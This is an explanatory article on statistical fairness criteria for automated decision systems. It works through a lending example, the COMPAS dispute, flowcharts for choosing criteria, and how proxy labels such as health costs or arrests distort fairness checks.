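# Ground truth labels and the choice of algorithmic fairness criteria

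## Which fairness criteria need to know the true outcome?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated decisions treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to measure it. Programs now inform decisions that loan officers, judges, doctors and hiring managers used to make alone. A program estimates whether an applicant will repay or a defendant will reoffend, and somebody acts on the estimate. Researchers check such a program against a fairness criterion, a statistical condition comparing how the program treats two groups, such as men and women. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, groups the dozens of proposed criteria into three basic kinds: independence, separation and sufficiency.

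Many of these criteria compare the program's predictions with what was true of each person, so somebody has to know what was true. Sometimes this becomes known without anyone having to judge it, as when a borrower repays or doesn't. Sometimes only careful human annotators can supply it, and some questions may have no true answer at all. Which criteria stay usable in each situation depends first on which quantities go into each formula.

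### A lender and 200 applicants

The simplest system to analyse is a binary classifier, a rule that takes facts about a person and returns one of two answers. For a bank that decides on loans, Ŷ = 1 (read "Y-hat") means the bank approves an applicant and Ŷ = 0 means it refuses. Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, Y = 0 means they would default, and G is the applicant's group. The label is the value of Y in the bank's data, and the ground truth is the correct value. We assume for now that the two always agree, even for people the bank turned away, though no real bank could arrange this.

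Each group has 100 applicants. In Group A, 50 would repay; the bank approves 50 people, and 40 of those repay. In Group B, 30 would repay; the bank approves 30, and 24 of those repay. The share of a group whose true outcome is positive is its base rate, so the base rates here are 50% and 30%. Setting the bank's decisions against the truth gives four cells for each group, a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

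| | Approved | Refused | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, would repay | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Group A, would default | 10 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Group B, would repay | 24 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) | 30 |
| Group B, would default | 6 (false positives) | 64 (true negatives) | 70 |

"Positive" means the answer coded as 1, which may be the unfavorable one, and this regularly confuses people. In a court that uses risk scores, the positive prediction is usually "high risk", so a false positive is a defendant whom the tool labels high risk but who does not reoffend.

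These eight counts yield every rate that the criteria below compare:

| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 20% | 8.6% |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 80% | 80% |

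Is the bank fair? By two of the four rates it treats the groups identically, and by the other two it does not.

### The criteria, one by one

Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same selection rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of approval for a member of Group A. The bank fails the criterion because its approval rates for the two groups are 50% and 30%. The criterion is also called statistical parity or independence, though "independence" usually refers to the general version, in which a score has the same distribution in both groups.

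Some gaps in approval may have a reason that everyone involved accepts. Conditional statistical parity allows for this by comparing selection rates only among people who share some legitimate factor E, such as an income band:

P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, G = B), for every value e

*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a hiring example in which an imaginary system picks both men and one of the two women from four applicants with the same education and experience. In another band, it picks the only man and the only woman. The criterion holds in the second band but fails overall, because it has to hold in every band. The result also depends heavily on the choice of E. As *Classification* points out, an employer who wants to keep a group out can set a needlessly high educational requirement, and conditioning on education would then hide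 the discrimination.

Equalized odds brings in the truth. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as the condition that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction, whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this means equal true positive rates, and with y = 0, equal false positive rates. The bank meets the first condition, since applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of approval in either group. It fails the second, since applicants who would default have a one in five chance of approval in Group A and about a one in twelve chance in Group B. Hardt and his co-authors also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only the y = 1 condition. They reasoned that people who will repay a loan should have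 an equal chance of getting one, but that the criterion need not cover those who will default. The bank satisfies equal opportunity. Both criteria belong to the family called separation.

Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the people the bank approved and compares how many of them turn out well:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The quantity on each side is precision, also called positive predictive value. At 80% in both groups, the bank passes.

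Many systems produce a score S before anyone turns it into a yes or no, and calibration is the corresponding condition on the score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of the tools that predict reoffending, states it as

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Calibration means that people with the same score have positive outcomes equally often in both groups. Some writers use the term for a slightly stronger condition, in which this frequency also equals the score, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. The difference matters little, since relabelling the scores can always turn the weaker condition into the stronger one. Predictive parity and calibration both belong to a family of criteria called sufficiency.

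Chouldechova warns that a well-calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once somebody sets a cut-off, because the people above the cut-off may have quite different scores in the two groups. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of 0.6 or more, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. In the first group, 40 of the approved applicants score 0.9 and 10 score 0.6. In the second, 10 score 0.9 and 20 score 0.6. Then 42 of 50 repay in the first group (84%) and 21 of 30 in the second (70%).

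Predictive parity is also weaker than sufficiency, which for a yes-or-no decision requires both approvals and refusals to be equally reliable across groups. Of the people the bank refused, 80% in Group A and 91% in Group B would have defaulted, so the bank satisfies predictive parity but not sufficiency. It likewise satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

### Conditioning on the label and needing it

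Sorted by their ingredients, the criteria look like this:

| Criterion | Compares groups among | Needs the true outcome? | The bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | all applicants | no | fails |
| Conditional statistical parity | people alike on a chosen factor | no | depends on the factor |
| Equalized odds | people with the same true outcome | yes | fails |
| Equal opportunity | people who would repay | yes | passes |
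| Predictive parity | people the bank approved | yes | passes |
| Calibration | people with the same score | yes | no scores to check |

Equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration all need the true outcome, Y, but they use it differently. Equalized odds and equal opportunity condition on Y, which appears to the right of the bar, so one has to sort people by true outcome before comparing groups. Predictive parity and calibration condition on the prediction or the score, and Y appears to the left of the bar as the outcome to be counted.

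Suppose the bank makes the same 200 decisions, but only 15 of the 30 approved applicants in Group B repay, instead of 24. The selection rates stay at 50% and 30%, so the result for demographic parity does not change. Precision in Group B drops from 80% to 50%, so predictive parity no longer holds. Someone who had only the list of decisions could not tell the two situations apart. Demographic parity uses only the column totals in the table of counts, while every label-based criterion needs at least one of the cells inside.

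A criterion can also look as if it needs the true outcome when it doesn't. Conditional statistical parity has the same form as separation, with E in place of Y, but it needs no label because the lender can read E from the application form. A safe test of whether a criterion needs labels is to look for Y on either side of the conditioning bar.

Sufficiency criteria, such as predictive parity, require the true outcome, but published guidance does not always make this clear. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021), a guide to choosing a metric, advises against criteria that rely on the true output when nobody can obtain it reliably, but it names only separation as such a family. Elsewhere, it correctly describes one of the sufficiency criteria as conditioning on the predicted outcome rather than the actual one. A reader who combines these passages could easily conclude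 that predictive parity is a safe fallback when labels are missing. But the guide also defines sufficiency in terms of the share of correct decisions, which nobody can calculate without the true outcomes. A survey, *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), is more helpful here because it lists calibration under criteria based on "predicted risk scores and actual outcomes".

Card and Smith (2020) make the same distinction in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*. They observe that demographic parity requires only the predictions, whereas equal opportunity and equal calibration also require the true outcome for everyone in the dataset, including people who received a negative prediction. Predictive parity, which they do not discuss, is a partial exception because it requires outcomes only for approved applicants, and a bank eventually sees those. Computing the true positive rate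 in Group A, however, requires knowing that 10 of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Label-based criteria depend on labels in two further cases where they can seem not to. The first is adjusting a system to satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues take an existing score and adjust the cut-offs for each group, sometimes with a random element. The adjusted system needs only a person's score and group, but the designer needs data on score, group and true outcome together to find the right cut-offs. The second is calibration, which models often achieve without a fairness constraint because they learn to match the labels. *Classification* reports that a standard model, trained without such a constraint to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. If the labels are wrong, the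 model will be calibrated to those labels rather than to the true outcome, and a calibration check against the same labels will not show the error.

### Why the bank cannot satisfy everything

The bank in the example passes equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds. Even with careful design, it could not satisfy equalized odds without giving something else up.

The best-known dispute over this point concerned COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe answered that, among defendants rated high risk, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend. Both read the data correctly, but ProPublica was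 comparing false positive rates and Northpointe was comparing precision.

Chouldechova showed why the two findings belong together. In any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

The identity follows from counting. The approved repayers make up a share p × (true positive rate) of the whole group, and for each of them there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision approved defaulters. Dividing the approved defaulters by all defaulters, whose share of the group is 1 − p, gives the formula for the false positive rate. The rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for Group A and (3/7) × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% for Group B. Because precision and true positive rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ in proportion to p ÷ (1 − p), the odds that a member of the group repays. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed,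 which covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so roughly equal precision was bound to produce some imbalance in the error rates.

The bank could equalize the false positive rates by raising Group B's to 20%, which means approving 14 of the 70 defaulters there alongside the same 24 repayers. Equalized odds would then hold, but precision in Group B would fall to 24 out of 38, or 63%. Or the bank could hold precision at 80% and lower Group A's false positive rate to 8.6%, which means approving about 4 defaulters and only about 17 of the 50 people who would repay. The true positive rate in Group A would then be 34%, against 80% in Group B. Chouldechova found a similar tradeoff for COMPAS. To match the false positive rates at equal precision, the tool would have had to miss around 70% of the Black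 defendants who did reoffend. At least in some cases, Chouldechova was inclined to let precision differ.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) restates the result with two narrow exceptions: the base rates are equal, or the system makes no false positives. A bank that approved 40 repayers in Group A, 24 in Group B and no defaulters would have equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal precision. It would still not fully satisfy sufficiency, because 10 of the 60 people it refused in Group A would have repaid (17%), compared with 6 of the 76 in Group B (8%).

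For scores, there are even fewer exceptions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered calibration within each group and two balance conditions: people who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out negative. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Benger and Ligett later showed that when a person's group can be determined from the data, relaxed versions of separation and sufficiency trade off along a convex curve.

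Demographic parity does not avoid the problem, because it also conflicts with the other two families. If both groups had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the bank would select 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B. Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. When base rates differ, selection rates can therefore be equal only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval, in which case the decisions carry no information about repayment. Demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold at all when base rates differ. If the bank approved the same share of each group, and approvals and refusals were equally reliable in both, the two groups would have to contain the same share of repayers.

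Going beyond pairs of criteria, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria, however long or well chosen, can certify that a system is fair. The proof treats a criterion as a check that some function of people's features, such as whether the system approves a person, has the same average in both groups. Two groups can match on every average in a finite list and still differ in the overall distribution of their features. Whenever they do, the paper explicitly constructs another function whose average differs between them. That function can be added to the list, but the same argument then applies to the longer list. The theorem is named after a game in which the player tries to catch every creature.

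The 2016 and 2017 results concern criteria that cannot hold together. Under the new theorem, every criterion on the list can hold, but that does not prove much, even when base rates are equal. Smola and Smola also derive the older conflicts from the theorem by extending the list until it leaves no gaps. When base rates are unequal, a score that fully meets both independence and sufficiency cannot exist, and a score that fully meets either other pair of the three families is useless or perfect. The standard is demanding because any difference between the groups' distributions counts as a potential violation. The theorem does not settle whether a particular difference matters for a particular decision. A finite list can be enough when people's features can take only a limited number of values.

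Better labels would not remove these conflicts. The bank's labels were perfect by assumption, even for the people it refused, and it still could not have equal error rates and equal precision at a useful level of accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the procedure knows the exact probability of a positive outcome for every combination of features, and the impossibility still holds. Perfect prediction would remove it, but perfect labels do not guarantee perfect prediction. A label records after the event whether someone repaid, while a prediction has to be made beforehand, from features that seldom determine the outcome. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a human loan officer with flawless records would face the same choice.

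## What does the ground truth rule say, and who proposed it?

No system can satisfy every fairness criterion at once, so several research groups have published flowcharts to help designers choose. One of them, the Fairness Compass, includes an explicit rule about ground truth. Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki, researchers at the French insurer AXA, introduced the Compass in 2021 in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*. The user answers questions about a planned system and follows a decision tree to a recommended criterion. In an online version, designers can record the reason for each answer so that the people affected can read it.

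The rule applies when nobody can observe the true outcome or produce it in a trustworthy way. In that case, Ruf and Detyniecki advise against criteria that rely on the true outcome and recommend the independence family, which includes demographic parity. They reason that a model's accuracy and any criterion that conditions on the label are both measured against the labels, so unreliable labels make both unreliable. They illustrate the rule with examples but do not test it on data.

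### The three situations

In the first situation, somebody can observe the correct outcome. A biopsy and a laboratory examination show whether a tumour is benign or malignant, so the label records a measurement. In the second, careful people can give the answer, although no instrument can. For example, annotators can look at photographs of animals and write down the species. In the third, the truth does not exist, and the labels are subjective decisions based on somebody's experience. The guide's best example is software that learns to describe photographs in words. The people who tag the training pictures decide which objects to mention and how to describe them, and if only a few people do the tagging, their habits shape the labels.

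Ruf and Detyniecki also discuss reoffending, which does not fit neatly into any of the three. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime is a matter of fact, but the court has to predict it, and the police may never find out. The second problem is more serious, because a bank also has to predict whether borrowers will repay, but it eventually learns whether they did. Ruf and Detyniecki distinguish truth that exists but is unavailable, as with undetected crime, from truth that does not exist, but they give the same advice for both.

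The answer to the ground truth question can be "yes" even if the labels are imperfect. In *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* (2021), a companion paper, the same two researchers consider an imaginary AI tool that detects Covid-19 within minutes, and want to check whether it is fair between people under 60 and older people. They answer "yes" because a laboratory PCR test, which is slower but highly accurate, can serve as the ground truth.

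In the original rule, label-based criteria are only "not recommended". Mirjam Bamberger, an AXA executive, was less careful in the company's publicity and turned the advice into "never". According to AXA's *The Fairness Compass*, the tool is now part of a World Economic Forum library on AI fairness, so some readers will probably see the rule without the reasoning behind it.

### The order of the questions

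The ground truth question is not the first in the tree. The main questions come in this order:

1. **Policy.** If a law, a regulation or an internal guideline commits the organisation to reducing inequality between groups, only the independence family remains. The user then chooses between equal numbers and equal proportions. If ten women and two men apply for a job, equal numbers could mean inviting two of each, and equal proportions five women and one man.
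2. **Base rates.** If the user takes the base rates to be equal across groups, again only independence remains. If they differ and the criterion should reflect this, the user considers separation and sufficiency.
3. **Ground truth.** The user decides whether the true outcome is available or people can reliably produce it.
4. **Label bias.** If the labels come from human decisions, the designer should try to correct them. If the correction does not work well enough, the truth counts as missing and the advice is independence.
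5. **Precision or recall.** Recall is another name for the true positive rate. When a positive prediction harms people, as in a fraud investigation, fairness usually depends more on precision, which leads to sufficiency. When it helps them, as with a loan, recall tends to matter more, which leads to separation.

Further questions are whether there are legitimate reasons for a gap between groups, whether the system produces a score or a yes-or-no answer, and which kind of error matters more.

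The rule doesn't mention sufficiency, but the position of the tree's fifth question makes up for this. Users of the tree choose between precision and recall only after concluding that some reliable ground truth is available. This order keeps them from using sufficiency without labels, but it doesn't protect a reader who knows only the rule.

### Base rates before ground truth

The second question, about base rates, is hard to answer at this stage because measuring a base rate requires true outcomes, and the user has not yet established whether there are any. Ruf and Detyniecki allow for this by writing that base rates may be "assumed or expected" to be equal. Their example of unequal rates is that women account for 99% of breast cancer cases, but people know this only because doctors have diagnosed the cancers.

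When outcomes are hidden, we cannot tell from the records whether two groups have equal base rates. Suppose that, according to police records, 30 of 100 released prisoners in one group reoffended, and 20 of 100 in another. These figures could be accurate, or 40 people could have reoffended in each group, with the police catching three quarters of them in the first group and half in the second. Someone who believes the second explanation should answer that the base rates are equal, and Ruf and Detyniecki accept a flaw in the data collection as a reason for that answer. But this is already a judgment about faulty labels, which the tree leaves for questions three and four.

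They link the choice of fairness criterion to two worldviews that Friedler and colleagues described in 2016. Under "what you see is what you get", recorded differences between groups are real. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same base rates, and any recorded difference is a bias to correct. A worldview can substitute for missing measurements, but it remains an assumption.

If the ground truth is missing, the order does not change the result. Someone who assumes equal base rates arrives at independence immediately, and someone who assumes unequal ones arrives there a step or two later. The longer route is odd, though, because the user has just said that the criterion should reflect a real difference between the groups and is then advised to use one that ignores it. Taken literally, this advice would require a breast cancer screening tool without reliable diagnoses to flag the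 same share of men as of women.

The order of the questions matters more when good labels exist. A team that assumes equal base rates leaves the tree at the second question, before considering the labels that could test that assumption. The imaginary bank with 200 applicants had perfect labels and base rates of 50% and 30%. If its managers had started from "we're all equal", they would have adopted demographic parity without checking the labels. Asking about ground truth first would avoid this, at least when "equal" is meant as a factual claim. Ruf and Detyniecki also accept "we're all equal" as a deliberate correction for past discrimination, which no measurement could refute.

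### Available truth and reliable labels

Ruf and Detyniecki cite two earlier attempts by other groups to guide the choice of fairness criteria, the prediction-auditing toolkit Aequitas and a 2020 workshop paper by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi. The full survey by Makhlouf and colleagues contains a much larger decision diagram. Each path through that diagram marks criteria as suitable, inadvisable or prohibited for a case, and any criterion not on the path remains acceptable.

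Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish between whether ground truth is available and whether the label is reliable. They define ground truth as an outcome that someone has observed, such as the result of a flawless blood test. A recruiter's past decision to hire someone does not qualify, even if the recruiter tried hard to be objective. Such a label can still be reliable, depending on how people collected it and how rigorously they checked it. They accept a label-based criterion if ground truth is available or the label is reliable, provided the user does not suspect historical bias or faulty measurement. Otherwise, they recommend demographic parity. The labels on the animal photographs would count as reliable under this test, so the two tools often give the same result.

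When the ground truth is known, Makhlouf and colleagues warn against demographic parity unless a law or standard requires equal selection rates, because it can make a fair system look unfair or hide unfairness in a biased one. Their example is the New York police practice of stopping and frisking pedestrians, where a search shows whether a person was carrying anything illegal, but only for the people the police stopped. Lending has a similar problem, for which they recommend predictive parity.

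The survey is not always consistent about how good the label must be. In one place, a label-based criterion requires a "reliable" label, and in another only an "available" one, which almost any dataset would have. The survey also recommends demographic parity for predicting reoffending, because the police patrol minority areas more heavily and so make more arrests there, but elsewhere accepts equal false positive rates for criminal risk assessment, which nobody can compute without knowing who reoffended. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram can mislead people who read it too categorically, and that measurement bias can make it harder to navigate.

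### Changing the target

Whether the ground truth is available also depends on what the designer decides to predict, which I think is the most useful point in the survey. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a college that wants software to help with admissions. If the label records whether the college admitted an applicant, there is no ground truth, because the label is a committee's opinion. If it records whether the student graduated with a high grade average, the ground truth is available, because the college can look it up a few years later.

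The applicants and their forms are the same in both cases, but changing the target changes what the label-based criteria measure. If the target is "admitted", equal opportunity means that applicants whom the committee would have admitted have the same chance of being selected in every group, so software that copied a prejudiced committee perfectly would pass. If the target is "graduated with a high grade", equal opportunity compares applicants who would go on to do well, and the same software could fail.

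The change has drawbacks. The college has to wait years for its labels, gets them only for the students it admitted, and has to accept that high grades are what it wants to select for. Some human judgment also remains, because teachers award the grades. A new target can even make things worse. If a court replaced "reoffended" with "had a new arrest", the label would be observable and easy to look up, but the court would be predicting police activity as well as crime.

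### Do other selection tools include the question?

Researchers at the University of Chicago developed the Aequitas fairness tree, and the version that the City of Amsterdam printed in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a question about labels. The user first chooses between fairness in representation, meaning who the system selects, and fairness in errors. The question "Do you trust the labels?" follows only on the error branch. A user who answers no arrives at counterfactual fairness, which roughly means that a decision should stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. Checking this requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about a person, and the handbook concedes that people rarely agree on such a model.

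This differs from the advice of Ruf and Detyniecki, and the handbook is not entirely consistent about it either. Outside the tree, it recommends demographic parity for data with known historical biases, on the grounds that errors in the recorded outcomes do not affect it. It also says that the labels in most datasets are trustworthy, just after giving the example of a fraud dataset whose labels, "high risk" and "low risk", look more like assessments than observed outcomes.

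The toolkit's documentation, DSSG's *Welcome to Aequitas*, states that an audit of errors needs "actual outcomes (label values)" for everyone in the population. This wording equates the label with the truth. In slides for a 2023 workshop, *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng, members of the team behind the tree, describe it only as a starting point for a conversation between technical experts, policy makers and the people affected. A pilot version by Cheng tells users who cannot answer a question to try both branches and pick the result they prefer. This advice is reasonable for a question about values, but less so for one about whether the records are correct.

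AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, has a fairness tree adapted from Aequitas, but without the question about labels. The AI Verify Foundation lists three questions: what the user considers fair, whose treatment matters most, and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. The third helps the user choose between dividing by the predictions and dividing by the true values, so it assumes that the true values are known. The user must first name a "qualified group", which the foundation defines in a step-by-step guide as the people who are supposed to receive the benefit. Version 2.0 keeps the tree, and the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* tells users to upload a ground truth dataset.

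| Tool | Question about the truth | Advice if the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness Compass | Is the truth available, or can people reliably produce it? | independence, if correcting the labels fails |
| Makhlouf and colleagues' diagram | Is the truth available, or is the label reliable? | demographic parity |
| Aequitas tree, as printed by Amsterdam | Do you trust the labels? (error branch only) | counterfactual fairness |
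| AI Verify tree | none | none |

The AI Verify Foundation's worked example shows why the missing question matters. Its imaginary model predicts whether a job applicant "will get the job". The user wants qualified candidates to receive offers, so the tree leads to equal true positive rates. But getting a job is an employer's decision, like "admitted" in the college example. If the uploaded file records who got the job, the test will compare how often the model agrees with past offers, and it will count a qualified woman whom the employer turned down as unqualified.

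## When does a recorded outcome count as the truth?

Suppose a hospital uses a program to predict from patients' records who has a certain infection. Every patient then takes a laboratory test that is almost never wrong, whatever the program predicted, and the hospital keeps the results. An auditor can use them to fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix for each group and compute every fairness criterion. But the results don't determine which criterion the program should satisfy. If the infection is more common in one group, the hospital has to make an ethical choice about whether it is worse to miss infections in one group or to treat healthy people in the other.

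The hospital's record can serve as the truth because it meets four conditions:

1. It measures the target itself. The hospital wants to know who is infected, and the test detects infection.
2. It covers everyone, including the patients whom the program predicted to be healthy.
3. It is equally accurate in each group.
4. The decision does not alter the outcome before somebody records it.

Lenders break the second condition whenever they refuse someone a loan. The fourth is easier to overlook. If the hospital treated patients based on the prediction and tested them a week later, the patients it had cured would test negative and count as false positives, so a more effective treatment would make the program look less accurate.

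The third condition can fail even for something as simple as height, an example that Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use in *Measurement and Fairness*. A person with a ruler makes small errors, but these average out over many measurements. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, so averaging does not remove the error. The error also depends on the group, because men exaggerate more often and by a larger amount.

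Failures of the first condition are harder to notice because the record is often accurate about something else. A patient's bill may correctly show $5,000, and a defendant's record may correctly show an arrest in March, but problems arise when someone uses the bill as a measure of illness or the arrest as a measure of crime.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing, more appointments and better coordinated care. These programs are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

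Outside researchers can rarely examine such software closely, but Obermeyer's team had its inputs, its predictions, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

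The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that patients with high costs have high needs. Its scores were well calibrated for costs. Among patients with the median score, costs the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the scores were not well calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

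Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Every patient in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still find it hard to travel to a clinic or get time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. When cost is the label for health needs, a model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients.

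The researchers estimated in two ways how much difference a better system would make. In one, a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap in health was, but no actual model produced the 46.5% figure.

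The researchers also trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the label. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
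| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own label best, but all three predict the other labels reasonably well. The choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group, though it might seem a minor detail to someone who compared the models only on predictive accuracy.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

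The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index of both health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The study also addresses the fourth condition. The extra care could have improved the health of the patients with the highest scores, making their scores look too high. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

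Their measure of health, a count of chronic conditions, depends on diagnosis. Patients who make fewer visits to doctors receive fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate how ill Black patients were, in which case the true gap is larger than reported. The laboratory results support the main finding, but they also require a visit. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single precise measure. They also call the choice of cost reasonable, since one purpose of the program is to save money. If that were its only purpose, cost would be close to the real target, and the same software would be much easier to defend.

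The study ended with an unpaid collaboration to put better labels into a future version of the product. The researchers also released a synthetic copy of the data. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, a commentary in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) drew the further lesson that developers who cannot observe access to care should at least draw up a causal model of how it affects costs, so that others can question their assumptions.

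### Construct validity

Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of problem, and Jacobs and Wallach brought the social scientists' vocabulary into research on algorithmic fairness. A construct is something important that nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers represent it with a measurement, such as cost or arrest. Construct validity is how well the measurement captures the construct.

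Validity differs from reliability, which only means getting similar results when nothing has changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching quality one year and 96 the next, so that measure was probably unreliable. Medical costs can be perfectly reliable and still be a poor measure of need.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which amount to seven questions about a label:

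| Aspect | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Sicker patients do tend to cost more. |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Costs reflect access to care as well as health. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that have already passed these tests? | Agreement between two scores proves little if both use arrests. |
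| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Only 18% of the patients selected by cost were Black, although Black patients were sicker. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in it? | Patients with equal predicted costs differed in health. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Income, as a measure of social status, fits the link between status and health, except for students from rich families. |
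| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on extra care. |

Computer scientists mostly test whether a model predicts the label for people outside its training data. None of the seven questions is about that, and the cost model would have passed such a test easily.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and the framework sets no threshold for accepting a label, so two careful teams could disagree about the same one. Answering the framework's questions also requires data besides the label. The hospital could compare bills with blood tests because it had both, but a court has no comparable data on crime.

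### Arrest as a proxy for offending

COMPAS, the risk tool at the centre of ProPublica's 2016 report, defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. The police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many offences never lead to an arrest. How much this distorts a comparison between racial groups depends on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites limited evidence that unequal policing plays no major part in arrests for violent crime. For drug offences, by contrast, surveys find that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The evidence dates from 2014 and 2015. The minor offences for which unequal policing is most plausible make up most of the arrests in the data.

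*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two studies that compared police records with behaviour. In Seattle, the police concentrated on certain areas and, among people who delivered drugs, arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people. In the other study, researchers used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people sped, and found that the police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for speeding.

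When the recorded outcome is a bad proxy, giving a model more information can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there. But a model that learns from arrests will give that person a higher score, because the police are more likely to make another arrest there. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime.

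Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general result. Developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the errors in the proxy are purely random, extra inputs still help. Developers can calculate an input's relationship with the proxy from their data, but they usually have to assume its relationship with the true outcome. The researchers also had to make such assumptions. They had real rearrest data for 25,918 felony cases from a large US county but simulated the offences, and which model performed better depended on what they assumed about neighbourhoods. Obermeyer's data include both spending and health, so there they could compare against an actual measure of need.

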